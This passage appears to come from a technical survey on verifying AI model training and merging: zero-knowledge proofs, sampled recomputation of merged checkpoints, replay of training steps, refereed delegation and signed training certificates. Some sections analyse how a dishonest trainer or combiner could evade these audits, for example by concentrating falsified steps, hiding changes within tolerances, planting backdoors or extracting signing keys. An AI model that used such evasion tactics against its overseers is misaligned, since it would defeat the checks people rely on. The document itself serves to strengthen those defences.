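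Proving time does not depend on the number of training steps. For texts of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. The timings come from tests of individual operations and cover only the main ones, so a complete proof would take longer. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers.

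A proof of the loss checks the merged model's performance, not whether the merge was done correctly. It passes if a combiner leaves out one of three models and the result still reaches the required loss, and it fails if a correct merge of unsuitable models does not. A buyer who cares about both could combine a linear fingerprint, which would show that the published weights are the stated average, with a proof of the loss, which would show that they perform as promised. Both would have to refer to the same rounded weights, or the combiner could merge one model honestly and test another.

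A valid proof of a forward pass is, by itself, weak evidence of the model's quality. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider chooses weights that make a large network behave like a much smaller one. The proof is still valid because the provider ran the large network.

### The claim about frontier training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim in this field. Rules for the most capable models increasingly depend on the total computation used in training, but Peigné and colleagues point out that regulators rely on developers' own reports of it. As Xia and colleagues describe the proposal, the developer commits to the training data flow with Merkle trees in real time, and devices on the network observe the traffic between machines.

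At measured speeds, proving every step of such a run would take too much computation. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the step it covers, proving the whole run would need 1,000 times the developer's hardware or 1,000 times as long. Xia and colleagues give roughly this ratio for VeriLoRA's published times.

Proving a random sample of steps is more realistic. Suppose a run has a million steps and the developer can use 1% as much computation for proofs as for training. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computation as running it, the developer can prove ten steps. A developer who falsified 10% of the steps would then have a 65% chance of being caught. The chance falls to 9.6% if 1% of the steps were falsified, and to 1 in 100,000 if only one was. If proving a step takes 10,000 times as much computation as running it, the developer can prove only one step.

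Sampling smaller pieces improves these odds. If each step divides into 1,000 pieces that take equal compute, the same budget covers 10,000 pieces, and sampling would almost certainly catch a developer who falsified 1% of all pieces. A single false step would still escape detection about 99% of the time, even if every piece of it was wrong. Only the nonlinear work inside each machine needs sampling, because a fingerprint check takes little enough compute to run on every sum between machines.

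The commitments also add training time and storage. Xia and colleagues cite a system that commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and later repeats randomly chosen parts of the computation on trusted hardware. It slowed training by 11% to 36%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples, so keeping the values for a billion examples would take roughly 90 to 150 million gigabytes. According to Xia and colleagues, Peigné and colleagues list network taps that can keep up with full-speed traffic as an open problem.

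Number formats are a further difficulty because developers train in floating point, while the provers that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to whole numbers. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the weights. To make the two match, the developer must either train in a format that suits the proof system or prove every floating-point rounding, which brings back the overhead of bits and lookups. Xia and colleagues consider it an open question whether training in proof-friendly formats preserves accuracy.

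*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also proposes sampling from records that the developer committed to in advance. Its preferred method is to rerun the sampled computations on isolated machines. Zero-knowledge proofs are "tentative plan B", for use if they mature enough to become the better choice.

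## Experiments on checking merged checkpoints from samples

Merging takes so little arithmetic that a verifier can repeat parts of it instead of asking for a proof. If the verifier is allowed to see some of the parents (the models that were merged), it can pick random pieces of the merged checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), recompute them from the matching pieces of the parents, and compare.

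### Committing, sampling and recomputing

The audit has five steps.

1. All parties cut the weights into blocks in the same way, so that block 57 covers the same weights in every model.
2. Each parent's owner publishes the Merkle root of its blocks.
3. The combiner announces the merging rule with all its settings and publishes the root of the merged checkpoint.
4. The verifier chooses blocks at random.
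5. The owners and the combiner open those blocks. The verifier checks the openings against the roots, recomputes each merged block and compares it with the published one.

The verifier must choose last, because a combiner who knew the sample in advance could merge only those blocks honestly.

An 8-billion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight splits into 10,000 blocks of 1.6 megabytes. Opening 300 blocks from each of three parents and the merged model requires transferring 1.9 gigabytes, compared with 64 gigabytes for all four models in full. The Merkle hashes add about 134 kilobytes per model.

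Suppose k of the N merged blocks are wrong and the verifier opens s different ones. The first is correct with probability (N − k)/N, the second with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The verifier therefore misses every wrong block with probability

(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − s + 1)/(N − s + 1).

With 10,000 blocks, 100 of them wrong and 300 opened, the product is about 0.047, so the audit finds an error about 95% of the time. The simpler formula (1 − k/N)ˢ gives almost the same answer, 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, and shows that the sample needed depends on the fraction of wrong blocks and hardly at all on model size. With ten wrong blocks, the audit succeeds 26% of the time. With one, the product reduces to 1 − s/N, and the audit succeeds 3% of the time. To catch a single wrong block 95% of the time, the verifier would have to open 9,500 blocks.

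If a combiner used the wrong coefficient or left out a parent, nearly every block would be wrong, so a handful of samples would be enough to detect the error. Altering one small tensor might affect only one block, which a small sample could miss. Fingerprints would detect even a single wrong weight, but only if the merge rule is a weighted sum.

Deriving the sample from the merged checkpoint's root would mean the parties don't have to trust the verifier's choice, but the combiner could then privately try forgeries until the sample missed every wrong block, as the server can in EIFL. With 100 wrong blocks, about one sample in 21 misses them all. The randomness must come from a source the combiner cannot predict or influence, such as a public lottery drawn after the commitment.

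Sampling also exposes part of each parent. One audit reveals 3% of the weights, and ten audits with fresh samples reveal about 26%.

### Weighted averages, TIES, DARE and SLERP

In a weighted average, each merged weight depends only on the weights at the same position in the parent models, and in the base model if the coefficients do not add up to one. To check a merged weight, the verifier needs those weights, the coefficients, the number formats and the rounding rule, but no other part of any model.

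TIES merges task vectors in three steps, which *Towards Reversible Model Merging for Low-Rank Weights* (Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) calls trim, elect sign and merge. It first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector and sets the others to zero. It then chooses a positive or negative sign for each position and averages the remaining changes that have that sign. For example, if three models have four weights each and TIES keeps the larger half of each model's changes, two changes per model remain after the first step.

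| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in model A | 5 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Changes in model B | −2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Changes in model C | −4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| A after trimming | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| C after trimming | −4 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Merged change | 5 | 4 | −3 | −6 |

For weight 1, the remaining changes are 5 and −4. They add up to 1, so the sign is positive and TIES keeps only the 5.

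A verifier who opened a block with weights 1 and 2 could not confirm the merged change of 5 to weight 1. If model B's change to weight 4 had been 1 instead of 3, the sampled block would look the same, but trimming would have kept B's −2 for weight 1. The changes to weight 1 would then be 5, −2 and −4. Their sum is negative, so the merged change would be −3, the average of −2 and −4.

The missing information is the cut-off, the size below which TIES drops a change. If the rule trims whole task vectors, each parent has one cut-off. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (Xia, 2026) describes trimming each tensor separately, which gives each parent one cut-off per tensor. A parent's cut-offs don't depend on the other parents, so its owner can compute them and publish them with the Merkle root. A verifier can roughly test a cut-off by measuring the share of sampled changes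 that exceed it, which should be about 20% at the setting Xia used. An exact test requires a count over the whole parent, or a proof of that count.

The sign vote also needs an exact definition. Xia describes it as adding up normalised changes, so large changes count for more, whereas Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri describe it as keeping the majority sign. For changes of 5, −1 and −1, simple addition gives a positive sign and a merged change of 5, while counting the signs gives a negative sign and a merged change of −1.

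DARE (drop and rescale) drops most changes at random. If it drops a fraction p, it divides the rest by 1 − p to compensate. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.003 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.03 otherwise, so its average is still 0.003. A verifier with the random seed can work out which changes were kept and check the merged values against their weighted sum. Without the seed, the verifier can only check that each merged value matches some combination of dropped and kept changes, so a combiner could choose what to drop.

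Publishing the seed alone may not be enough to make a merge reproducible. Xia ran DARE on the same eight image classifiers with the same settings in two programs and got average accuracies of 74.91% and 75.13%. One program included a tensor that the other left out. Both drew their random numbers in a single stream over the list of tensors, so removing one tensor shifted every later draw. The combiner therefore has to publish the generator and the exact list of tensors along with the seed. Deriving a separate seed for each block from the main seed and the block's position would let a verifier check one block without generating the numbers for all the others. The main seed should come from the parents' commitments, because otherwise the combiner could try many seeds and keep the one it preferred.

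SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) joins two models along an arc instead of a straight line. For tensors a and b, a mixing fraction t and an angle Ω between them, the merged tensor is

[sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] a + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] b, where cos Ω = a · b / (|a| |b|).

The angle depends on every weight in both tensors. Suppose t is one half, each parent's tensor has two weights, and the sampled block holds only the first weight, which is 1 in both parents. If the full tensors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), they are at right angles, so both coefficients are about 0.707 and the first merged weight is about 1.41. If both tensors are (1, 1), the angle is zero, so programs use a plain average instead and the first merged weight is 1.

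To check a block, the verifier needs the lengths |a| and |b| and the dot product a · b for the whole tensor. Each owner can supply the length of its own tensor, but computing the dot product requires both parent tensors. When t is one half, the two coefficients are equal at any angle, so the verifier cannot tell from the sampled blocks whether the combiner used the correct angle or made one up and used it consistently. The verifier could estimate the angle from the same sample, with some error.

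### Linear rules and block-by-block checks

Linearity determines whether fingerprints can check a merging rule, but sampling depends on how much of the parents is needed to compute each merged weight. The coordinate-wise median is nonlinear, so fingerprints can't check it, but a verifier can recompute any block of the result from the same block of each input. Subtracting a tensor's average from each of its entries, which turns (1, 2, 6) into (−2, −1, 3), is linear, but every result depends on the whole tensor. The low-frequency filter in Zheng and Wang's merging method, described earlier, is similar.

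| Rule | Is the result a weighted sum with known coefficients? | What a block check needs besides the blocks and the public settings |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Yes | Nothing |
| Coordinate-wise median | No | Nothing |
| TIES | No | Each parent's cut-off |
| DARE | Yes, given the random draws | The seed and the exact drawing procedure |
| SLERP | Yes, given the angle | Both lengths and the dot product for the tensor |
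| Subtracting a tensor's average | Yes | The average over the whole tensor |

For low-rank adapters, what a verifier should sample depends on whether the combiner merges the factors or their products. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri consider merging the factors the only practical option, because for a layer of 1,024 by 1,024 weights with adapters of rank 16, the merged product takes 1,048,576 numbers and the merged factors take 32,768. But in their tests on five language tasks, merging the factors caused what they call a catastrophic drop in performance. If the combiner averages the factors separately, a verifier can sample blocks of each factor. If it averages the products, each entry of the result depends on a full row of one factor and a full column of the other, which at rank 16 is only 32 numbers per parent. Sampling is therefore still practical as long as the blocks follow rows and columns.

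### Recovering undisclosed coefficients

Sometimes the base and the parents are public but the combiner does not disclose the merging coefficients, which can affect both accuracy and privacy. When Xia added the task vectors of the eight classifiers, average accuracy was 75.2% with a coefficient of 0.2 and more than ten points lower with 0.5. Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026), in *Differentially Private Model Merging*, mix models that protect their training data to different degrees, and choose the coefficients to meet a privacy target. Someone relying on that target would want to know whether the combiner used the promised coefficients. The coefficients alone would not be enough to confirm the privacy guarantee, which also depends on how each parent was trained.

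A verifier can recover the coefficients from the published weights. Let the two parents differ from the base by (2, 0, 4) and (0, 2, −2), and let the merged model differ from it by (1, 1, 1). The coefficients a and b must satisfy

- 2a = 1
- 2b = 1
- 4a − 2b = 1.

The first two equations give a = b = 0.5, and these values also satisfy the third, since 2 − 1 = 1. If the merged change were (1, 1, 2), the first two equations would give the same coefficients, but the third would require 1 to equal 2, so no weighted sum of these parents produces that model.

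With two parents, the verifier can solve for the coefficients using two suitable weights and test them on the rest, so a block of 800,000 weights provides 799,998 tests. The method fails if the parents' changes are proportional, because many pairs of coefficients then give the same result. A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because the combiner may have used TIES, further training, or different coefficients in each layer. The verifier can check for the last of these by fitting each tensor separately.

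Rounding turns the equations into ranges, because a weight stored in steps of 0.5 could have been up to 0.25 higher or lower before rounding. In the example, coefficients of 0.625 and 0.375 give a merged change of (1.25, 0.75, 1.75). If the base weights are whole numbers and the computer follows the standard rule of rounding ties to the even multiple of 0.5, the stored change is (1, 1, 2). An honest weighted sum can therefore produce the result that looked impossible, though not with any smaller step, because the third equation would then be off by less than 1.

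In real models, rounding can be about as large as the changes made by fine-tuning. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, and fine-tuning might move a typical weight by 0.0002. The verifier can therefore learn little about the coefficients from one weight, but a least-squares fit over many weights averages out the rounding errors. For a block of 800,000 weights and two unrelated parents, the typical error in a coefficient would be about 0.0002. If the fit gives 0.3001, the verifier can guess that the combiner used 0.3, recompute the block with that value and require every stored weight to match.

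*modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that fits merge coefficients from sampled weights in this way. The tool measures how much of the error left by the best single parent disappears when the fit includes a second one. It does not rely on resemblance, because models from one family are so alike that almost any mixture of them resembles the merged model. The score is near 1 for an exact merge and about 0.4 for a merge fine-tuned afterwards. An unmerged fine-tune of one of the candidates scores about 0.25, because an irrelevant second parent always removes a little error by chance. The tool reports a merge only when the score is at least 0.30. Fitting layers separately also recovered how SLERP and similar methods vary the mixture with depth.

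This test is better evidence of ancestry than of correct arithmetic. The impossible change (1, 1, 2) would easily pass the threshold, because the first parent alone leaves an error of length 1 and adding the second reduces it by 59%, to 0.41. A high score means that a model probably descends from both parents, but verifying the arithmetic requires a remaining error no larger than rounding can explain.

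### The Occamy-1.0 merge

*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) reports sampled recomputation in a real merge. Occamy-1.0 is a 35-billion-parameter model for office tasks such as updating records and preparing files. To build it, the team trained two specialists from the same Qwen model, one for long tasks and one for shorter ones, and averaged their weights equally.

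Both checkpoints are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks and use only a few for each piece of text. The checkpoints could store the same subnetworks in different layouts, with a separate tensor or tensors for each subnetwork or with several subnetworks packed into one tensor. Averaging by position would then have combined unrelated weights. The team converted both checkpoints to a common layout and compared the matching parts by cosine similarity, which is near 1 for tensors that point in the same direction. The procedure stops the merge if any match is weak or ambiguous.

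It then added the weights in 32-bit floating point and converted the averages back to the parents' format. It copied tensors that existed in only one parent, including the draft head, an extra component for predicting several tokens ahead. After writing the merged files, the team separately recomputed a sample of the tensors and of the expert slices, and required them to match the files exactly.

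Exact agreement is realistic here because the rule is simple. Merging two parents takes only one addition per weight, so the order of addition cannot affect the result. If the parents are in bfloat16, the sum of two weights nearly always fits in the 24 significant bits of the 32-bit format, and halving it is exact, so rounding nearly always happens only in the final conversion.

The check guards against faulty software and damaged files. The team ran it themselves, so it doesn't protect an outsider against a dishonest combiner. The description also omits the sample size, which readers would need to calculate the probability of detection. An outside auditor would also need a list of the tensors that were copied rather than averaged, because a correctly copied tensor would otherwise look like a wrong average.

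An auditor cannot use the released model in place of the merged one either. The team continued with reinforcement learning after merging, so the blocks that this training changed would no longer match the average of the parents. Such a merge can be checked only if the developer commits to the merged checkpoint before training resumes and keeps it for the auditor.

*MergeSE* (2026), a tool for merging code models, checks whether two models are suitable for merging. It accepted two models fine-tuned from CodeBERT and rejected a pair with different base models because their tokenizers and architectures did not match. The rejected pair had the higher cosine similarity (0.102, against 0.077 for the accepted pair). Similarity scores therefore do not show that two models are suitable for merging, though they are useful for matching the tensors of related models, as in Occamy's case.

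None of these projects gives an outsider a proof that a published checkpoint is the stated merge of committed parents. A scheme designed for this may exist, and the general proof systems described earlier could be applied to merging. *modelDNA* comes closest to an outside audit, but it infers how a checkpoint was merged rather than verifying a stated merge.

### Reordered tasks in null-space merging

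Xia's own merging method shows how much two honestly computed merges can differ. For each weight matrix, it finds the 16 input directions along which each fine-tuned model changed the matrix most. It removes from each task vector the part that lies along the other models' directions, then adds up what remains. Merging eight image classifiers this way gave an average accuracy of 89.45%, almost 12 percentage points above TIES.

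A verifier cannot check a small block of the result, because the directions depend on whole matrices from all eight models. The smallest useful sample is a whole tensor, and the merge covers only 53 of them. Checking ten at random would find a single wrong tensor 19% of the time. The full merge takes about 61 seconds on an ordinary processor, so a verifier that has the parent models would do better to repeat the whole merge.

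Mathematically, the order of the eight tasks makes no difference. Xia tested this by running the merge with the tasks in three other orders, and the merged change differed by 0.19%, 0.17% and 0.17%. Nearly all of the difference came from three tensors.

| Part of the model | Relative movement after reordering |
|---|---|
| All 53 tensors | 0.0017 to 0.0019 |
| Token embedding | 0.023 |
| Learned positional embedding | 0.018 |
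| Text projection | 0.0016 |
| Attention and other internal layers | At most 0.0000013 |
| Any tensor, in 64-bit arithmetic | At most 0.000000000033 |

Rounding in the 32-bit arithmetic caused the differences, since repeating the test with more digits removed them (last row). Xia explains why so few tensors are affected. In two of them, the 16th and 17th directions are almost equally strong, so a tiny error can change which one is kept. In the positional embedding, the eight changes nearly cancel, so a small error is large relative to their sum. The first explanation seems incomplete, because reordering the list doesn't change a model's own matrix or its strongest directions, only the order in which the program combines the other models' directions. That step is sensitive to rounding where several of those directions nearly coincide, which may contribute to the differences.

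Xia recommends comparing accuracies, not weights, when reproducing the merge. That works for confirming the benchmark results, but it is a weak check on a combiner. These image tests never use the half of the model that processes text, which includes the token embedding and the text projection. A combiner could therefore replace both tensors with any values without changing any of the accuracies.

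### Exact agreement or a tolerance

A verifier who compares weights has to decide how large a difference to accept. One who required identical bytes would have rejected the honest reorderings, as well as a saved file from a related variant of the method that differed from Xia's recomputation by 2.8 parts in a million. Xia attributes that difference to rounding in storage.

A tolerance of two parts in a thousand for the whole model would accept all of these, but it is far too loose for most of the weights. The attention and other internal layers moved by at most 1.3 parts in a million, so the tolerance is more than a thousand times what rounding by an honest combiner requires there. A single total also lets the combiner concentrate all the permitted error in one weight. In a merged change of 100 million weights, two parts in a thousand of the total length is 20 times the typical change to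 one weight. Separate limits for each tensor and each weight prevent most of this.

Even a narrow limit per weight leaves the combiner a lot of freedom. If the verifier accepts either of two neighbouring values, the combiner can choose one bit per weight, or a gigabyte in a model with 8 billion weights. Honest rounding errors point in random directions and largely cancel, but a dishonest combiner can choose errors that all point the same way. In a layer that adds up 4,096 inputs of similar size, random errors of one step add up to about 64 steps, while coordinated errors can reach 4,096.

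A tolerance can also hide the use of a different merging rule. If two parent tensors have a cosine similarity of 0.999, SLERP at the halfway point uses coefficients of 0.500125 where a plain average uses 0.5, so its weights are 0.025% larger. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a weight by up to 0.39%, so a verifier who allows a difference of one bfloat16 step would accept the output of either rule as that of the other. An exact comparison could still distinguish them. When two parent weights are neighbouring bfloat16 values, their average lies exactly halfway between them, and SLERP's slightly larger coefficients make the result round up.

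Exact comparison is better when the parties can agree on the arithmetic in advance. For a weighted sum, they need to fix the order of the parents, the format for intermediate results and the rounding, or use integers. For null-space merging, they would also need to sort the tasks, for example by hash, and specify the software and hardware. Xia found that rerunning the merge on the same hardware reproduced the weights bit for bit. On other hardware, 64-bit arithmetic would probably allow a tolerance far smaller than one step of the model's storage format. After rounding to that format, the few remaining mismatches should occur where the unrounded value is almost exactly halfway between two storable values, and a verifier can check each one.

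## Experiments on replaying training updates

A verifier can replay a training step, much as it can recompute a merged block. It starts from the weights recorded before the step, runs the step again and compares the result with the weights recorded after it. Because the verifier runs the trainer's own program, replay works for any operation, including the medians, clipping and optimisers that fingerprints cannot check. It also takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

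To replay a training step, the verifier needs the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the batch of examples, the random numbers and the exact program. For a model with 8 billion weights in 32-bit format, the weights take 32 gigabytes and the Adam optimiser's averages another 64. The verifier's hardware must also reproduce the trainer's arithmetic.

### Logged checkpoints and sampled steps

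*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) described an early form of replay in which the trainer saves its weights at regular intervals, along with signatures of the data and a list of the examples used in each step. The verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and accepts each interval if the resulting weights are within a set distance of the saved ones. One intended use was distributed training, with a model owner checking the work of untrusted machines. Later work undermined the method's guarantees, and Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

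Newer systems still replay selected steps but aim for exact agreement. In a simple example, a model has a single weight, and each step moves it halfway towards the next data value. The data values are 4, 8, 2 and 6, and a dishonest trainer uses 10 instead of 8.

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trainer | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
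| Dishonest trainer | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The dishonest trainer's third and fourth steps are both correct for their starting points. The third, for example, starts at 6 and moves halfway to 2, which gives 4. The final weight is wrong, but only a replay of step 2 reveals the error. The verifier must also check that each step starts from the state where the previous one ended, or the trainer could join pieces of two different runs. This check only requires comparing hashes, so the verifier can do it for every step.

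If the verifier replays each step with probability p, it misses all of k wrong steps with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.02, it misses a single wrong step 98% of the time and all of 100 wrong steps about 13% of the time. The chance of catching at least one reaches 95% at 149 wrong steps. As with sampled blocks of a merged model, the trainer must commit to all its states before anyone draws the sample.

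The length of the run does not affect these probabilities, but a longer run means more steps to replay. Replaying 2% of an 80,000-step run means repeating about 1,600 steps. A dishonest trainer is least likely to be caught if it concentrates its changes in as few steps as possible, and a single step may be enough. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few data points can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. For most of their own training run, each batch held far more data than that, with 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

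### Verde and refereed delegation

Refereed delegation can find a single wrong step without relying on chance. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described it in 2013 for programs on ordinary processors. A client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their answers differ, a referee with little computing power looks for the first step where they disagree and repeats only that step.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to neural networks. Each trainer runs the whole job and sends the referee a hash of its final state. If the hashes differ, the referee searches for the first training step where the trainers diverged.

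Hashing the weights and optimiser state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip, so the trainers don't hash their state after every step. They save only N checkpoints and send the referee the hashes. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which the trainers agree and the first on which they differ. The trainers rerun the segment between those two, saving N checkpoints within it, and repeat the procedure until the segment is a single step. For an 80,000-step run, this takes four rounds with N = 20 and three with N = 100.

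With N checkpoints, each trainer repeats at most 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … of the original job. Arun and colleagues put this share at under 6% for 20 checkpoints and under 1.1% for 100. Saving more checkpoints reduces the repeated work but takes more storage. For an 8-billion-parameter model, at 32 gigabytes per copy of the weights, 20 checkpoints take 640 gigabytes and 100 take 3.2 terabytes. Including the Adam optimizer's running averages would triple both figures.

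To replay the whole disputed step, the referee would need enough memory to train the model, so Verde divides the step into operators, such as matrix multiplications. It arranges them in a graph that covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimiser. For each operator, the trainers record what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash from the search is the Merkle root of these records, so a trainer cannot change its records between the two phases.

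The referee compares the two lists of records in order and stops at the first difference. How it settles the dispute depends on what differs.

- If the trainers disagree about the operator or its connections, the referee consults the client's description of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source. For a weight, it asks for a Merkle proof that the value belongs to the agreed starting checkpoint. For the output of an earlier operator, it looks up the hash on which both trainers agreed.
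- If they agree about the inputs but not the output, the referee obtains the inputs and runs the operator itself.

In the one-weight example, both trainers report 2 after step 1, so the referee examines step 2. The honest trainer reads 8 from the dataset and the dishonest one reads 10. The referee can settle this by checking the dataset, without any arithmetic. If both had read 8 but one had calculated the halfway point between 2 and 8 as 6, the referee would repeat that calculation.

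The client itself can be the referee, because running one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources that the model needs. The largest operator in most language models also splits into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

The referee is guaranteed to accept the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. It also identifies every trainer that gave a different answer, and with more than two trainers it can settle disputes in pairs. If no trainer is honest, the referee accepts one of the wrong answers and rejects the others. If they all agree on the same wrong answer in advance, no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues therefore want trainers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same faults, as trainers in a shared data centre might.

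A trainer who follows the client's instructions honestly can still produce a bad model if the client's data is bad. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) apply the same idea to quality, by checking which of two models makes fewer errors. With two provers, one of them honest, the verifier can usually choose a model whose error rate is at most slightly higher, in relative terms, than the better model's, while looking up only one true answer itself. In the general case, however, the provers may need time exponential in the input size.

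### Getting the same bits on different hardware

Verde's referee compares hashes, so two honest trainers must produce identical bits. Many machine-learning frameworks have a deterministic mode, which repeats a calculation exactly on the same machine. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of the large language model DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on different hardware.

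One obstacle to replaying an update exactly is that floating-point sums round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, always adds numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum, so RepOps can compute many entries in parallel while adding the terms of each one in a fixed sequence.

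This leaves part of the processor idle. Multiplying large matrices took about 35% longer than with standard software on a T4 graphics processor and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090, although the paper's introduction puts the overhead below 30%. On an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, running the 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 58% longer and training it took 67% longer. On the T4, training took 374% longer. Even counting the duplicate run, Arun and colleagues expect refereed delegation to require less than ten times the work of the original job, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof.

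A fixed order is not enough by itself. Donaghy and colleagues, who used a later version of RepOps to train OPEN-1B, describe several other differences between processors:

- Some compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. If numbers keep two significant digits, 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 is 0.01 with one rounding and 0 with two. RepOps always rounds twice.
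- Apple's graphics processors replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. RepOps replaces them with zero everywhere.
- The same random seed gives different numbers on different processors. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the way the work is divided does not matter.

Tensor cores are the units in modern graphics processors that multiply matrices fastest. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), each tensor core design has its own internal way of accumulating sums, so software cannot impose a common order of addition. The original RepOps supported only 32-bit floating point, which most hardware computes to a common standard.

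Exact sums avoid the problem because they give the same total in any order. OPEN-1B's linear layers multiply 8-bit integers on tensor cores and add the products as 32-bit integers. Each product is at most about 16,000 in magnitude, so a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of more than 130,000 of them without overflow. Gillespie's protocol also uses integers so that the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

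Rhyner and colleagues make sums exact in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. Processors normally add the products in a matrix multiplication in 32-bit floating point, which has 24 binary digits of precision. If the absolute values of the products, measured in a common unit, add up to less than 2²⁴, no partial sum needs rounding. The software tests this condition with a quick upper bound and recomputes the result exactly where the test fails. On their training data, 99.2% of matrix-multiplication outputs met the condition. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps had identical states on an AMD and an Nvidia processor.

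| System | Arithmetic | Hardware | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps, Arun and colleagues | 32-bit floating point in a fixed order | One Nvidia processor per trainer | Llama-1B training takes 67% longer on an A100 |
| OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues | Mostly 8-bit integers, with the remaining sums in a fixed order | Nvidia and Apple graphics processors, ordinary processors | Training takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |
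| CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues | Exact sums of 4-bit products | AMD MI350X and Nvidia GB200 | Steps take 11.8% to 60.5% longer with larger inputs |

The baselines differ. CertiSum's overhead is relative to ordinary 4-bit training, which is already fast, and OPEN-1B's is relative to optimised 16-bit training.

Verifiers can also accept results that are not bit-for-bit identical. *TAO* uses a similar search to find the disputed operator but allows each operator a calibrated error. It then checks the disputed operator's result against a theoretical limit on rounding error or, if that limit is too loose, uses a committee vote. Trainers can therefore use fast standard software, but a dishonest trainer can hide changes within the permitted error.

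### Training Witnesses

Verde requires at least two trainers to each do the whole job. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which a single trainer produces a certificate while it trains, and the verifier checks the certificate afterwards. A program on the trainer's own machines writes the certificate and replays randomly chosen steps. The replay uses the same hardware as the original step, which avoids differences between processors.

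Each training step goes as follows.

1. The program records a short value for the weights, one for the optimiser's state and one for the batch.
2. The trainer runs the step, and the program records the new weights and optimiser state in the same way.
3. The program derives a random number from these records and a secret. In the tests, this selected 1% of steps for replay.
4. For a selected step, the program restores the earlier state and runs the declared step again. It compares the short value for the weights, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight.
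5. The program signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, then replaces its signing key.

The hashes link the records into a chain, so nobody can later remove or reorder steps without breaking it. The program also limits the size of the compiled training step, because a trainer could otherwise hide undeclared data in the code.

To record the weights, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a narrow matrix of fixed random directions and hashes the result. This projection resembles a linear fingerprint, but its directions are public, so a trainer can look for weight changes that don't affect it. Liu and Sharma prove that with l directions, such a change must alter at least l + 1 weights in a row of the matrix.

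The proof gives little protection against a small hidden change. If a change escapes the projection, a replay catches it only when the one weight chosen for comparison is among those changed. If the change affects 22 of 2 billion weights and the program replays 1% of steps, the guaranteed chance of detection is 0.01 × 22 / 2,000,000,000, or about one in nine billion. The simple sampling formula gives 0.01, but that figure applies only if a replay reveals every wrong weight.

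Liu and Sharma inserted, removed and replaced training sequences, and the system detected nearly all the attacks that, according to earlier research, were large enough to poison a model effectively. These attacks were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch by replaying a sample of steps. A verifier that replays 1% of steps would miss all of 100 wrong steps about 37% of the time, and a single wrong step 99% of the time.

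Liu and Sharma also tried to change a 100-million-parameter model without changing its projection, and the projection detected every attempt they report. In exact arithmetic, such changes would not affect the projection, so the detections may have depended on rounding errors in the attack, and a more precise attack might succeed.

On two H100 processors, training a model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much processor memory. Part of the extra time is spent copying the optimiser's state to ordinary memory at every step, in case the program selects that step for replay. This copying can happen while the processors wait for each other's data. To save memory, the program recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones instead of storing them. In floating point, this can leave a small rounding error, which the formal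 proof does not account for.

### Trusting the program that signs the records

The certificate is only as trustworthy as the program that signs it, and that program runs on a machine that the trainer fully controls. Liu and Sharma protect the program with white-box cryptography, which hides the keys inside deliberately obscure code. They assume that the trainer cannot extract the code, alter it or imitate its behaviour. A trainer who did extract the keys could sign a record of a training run and successful replays that never took place.

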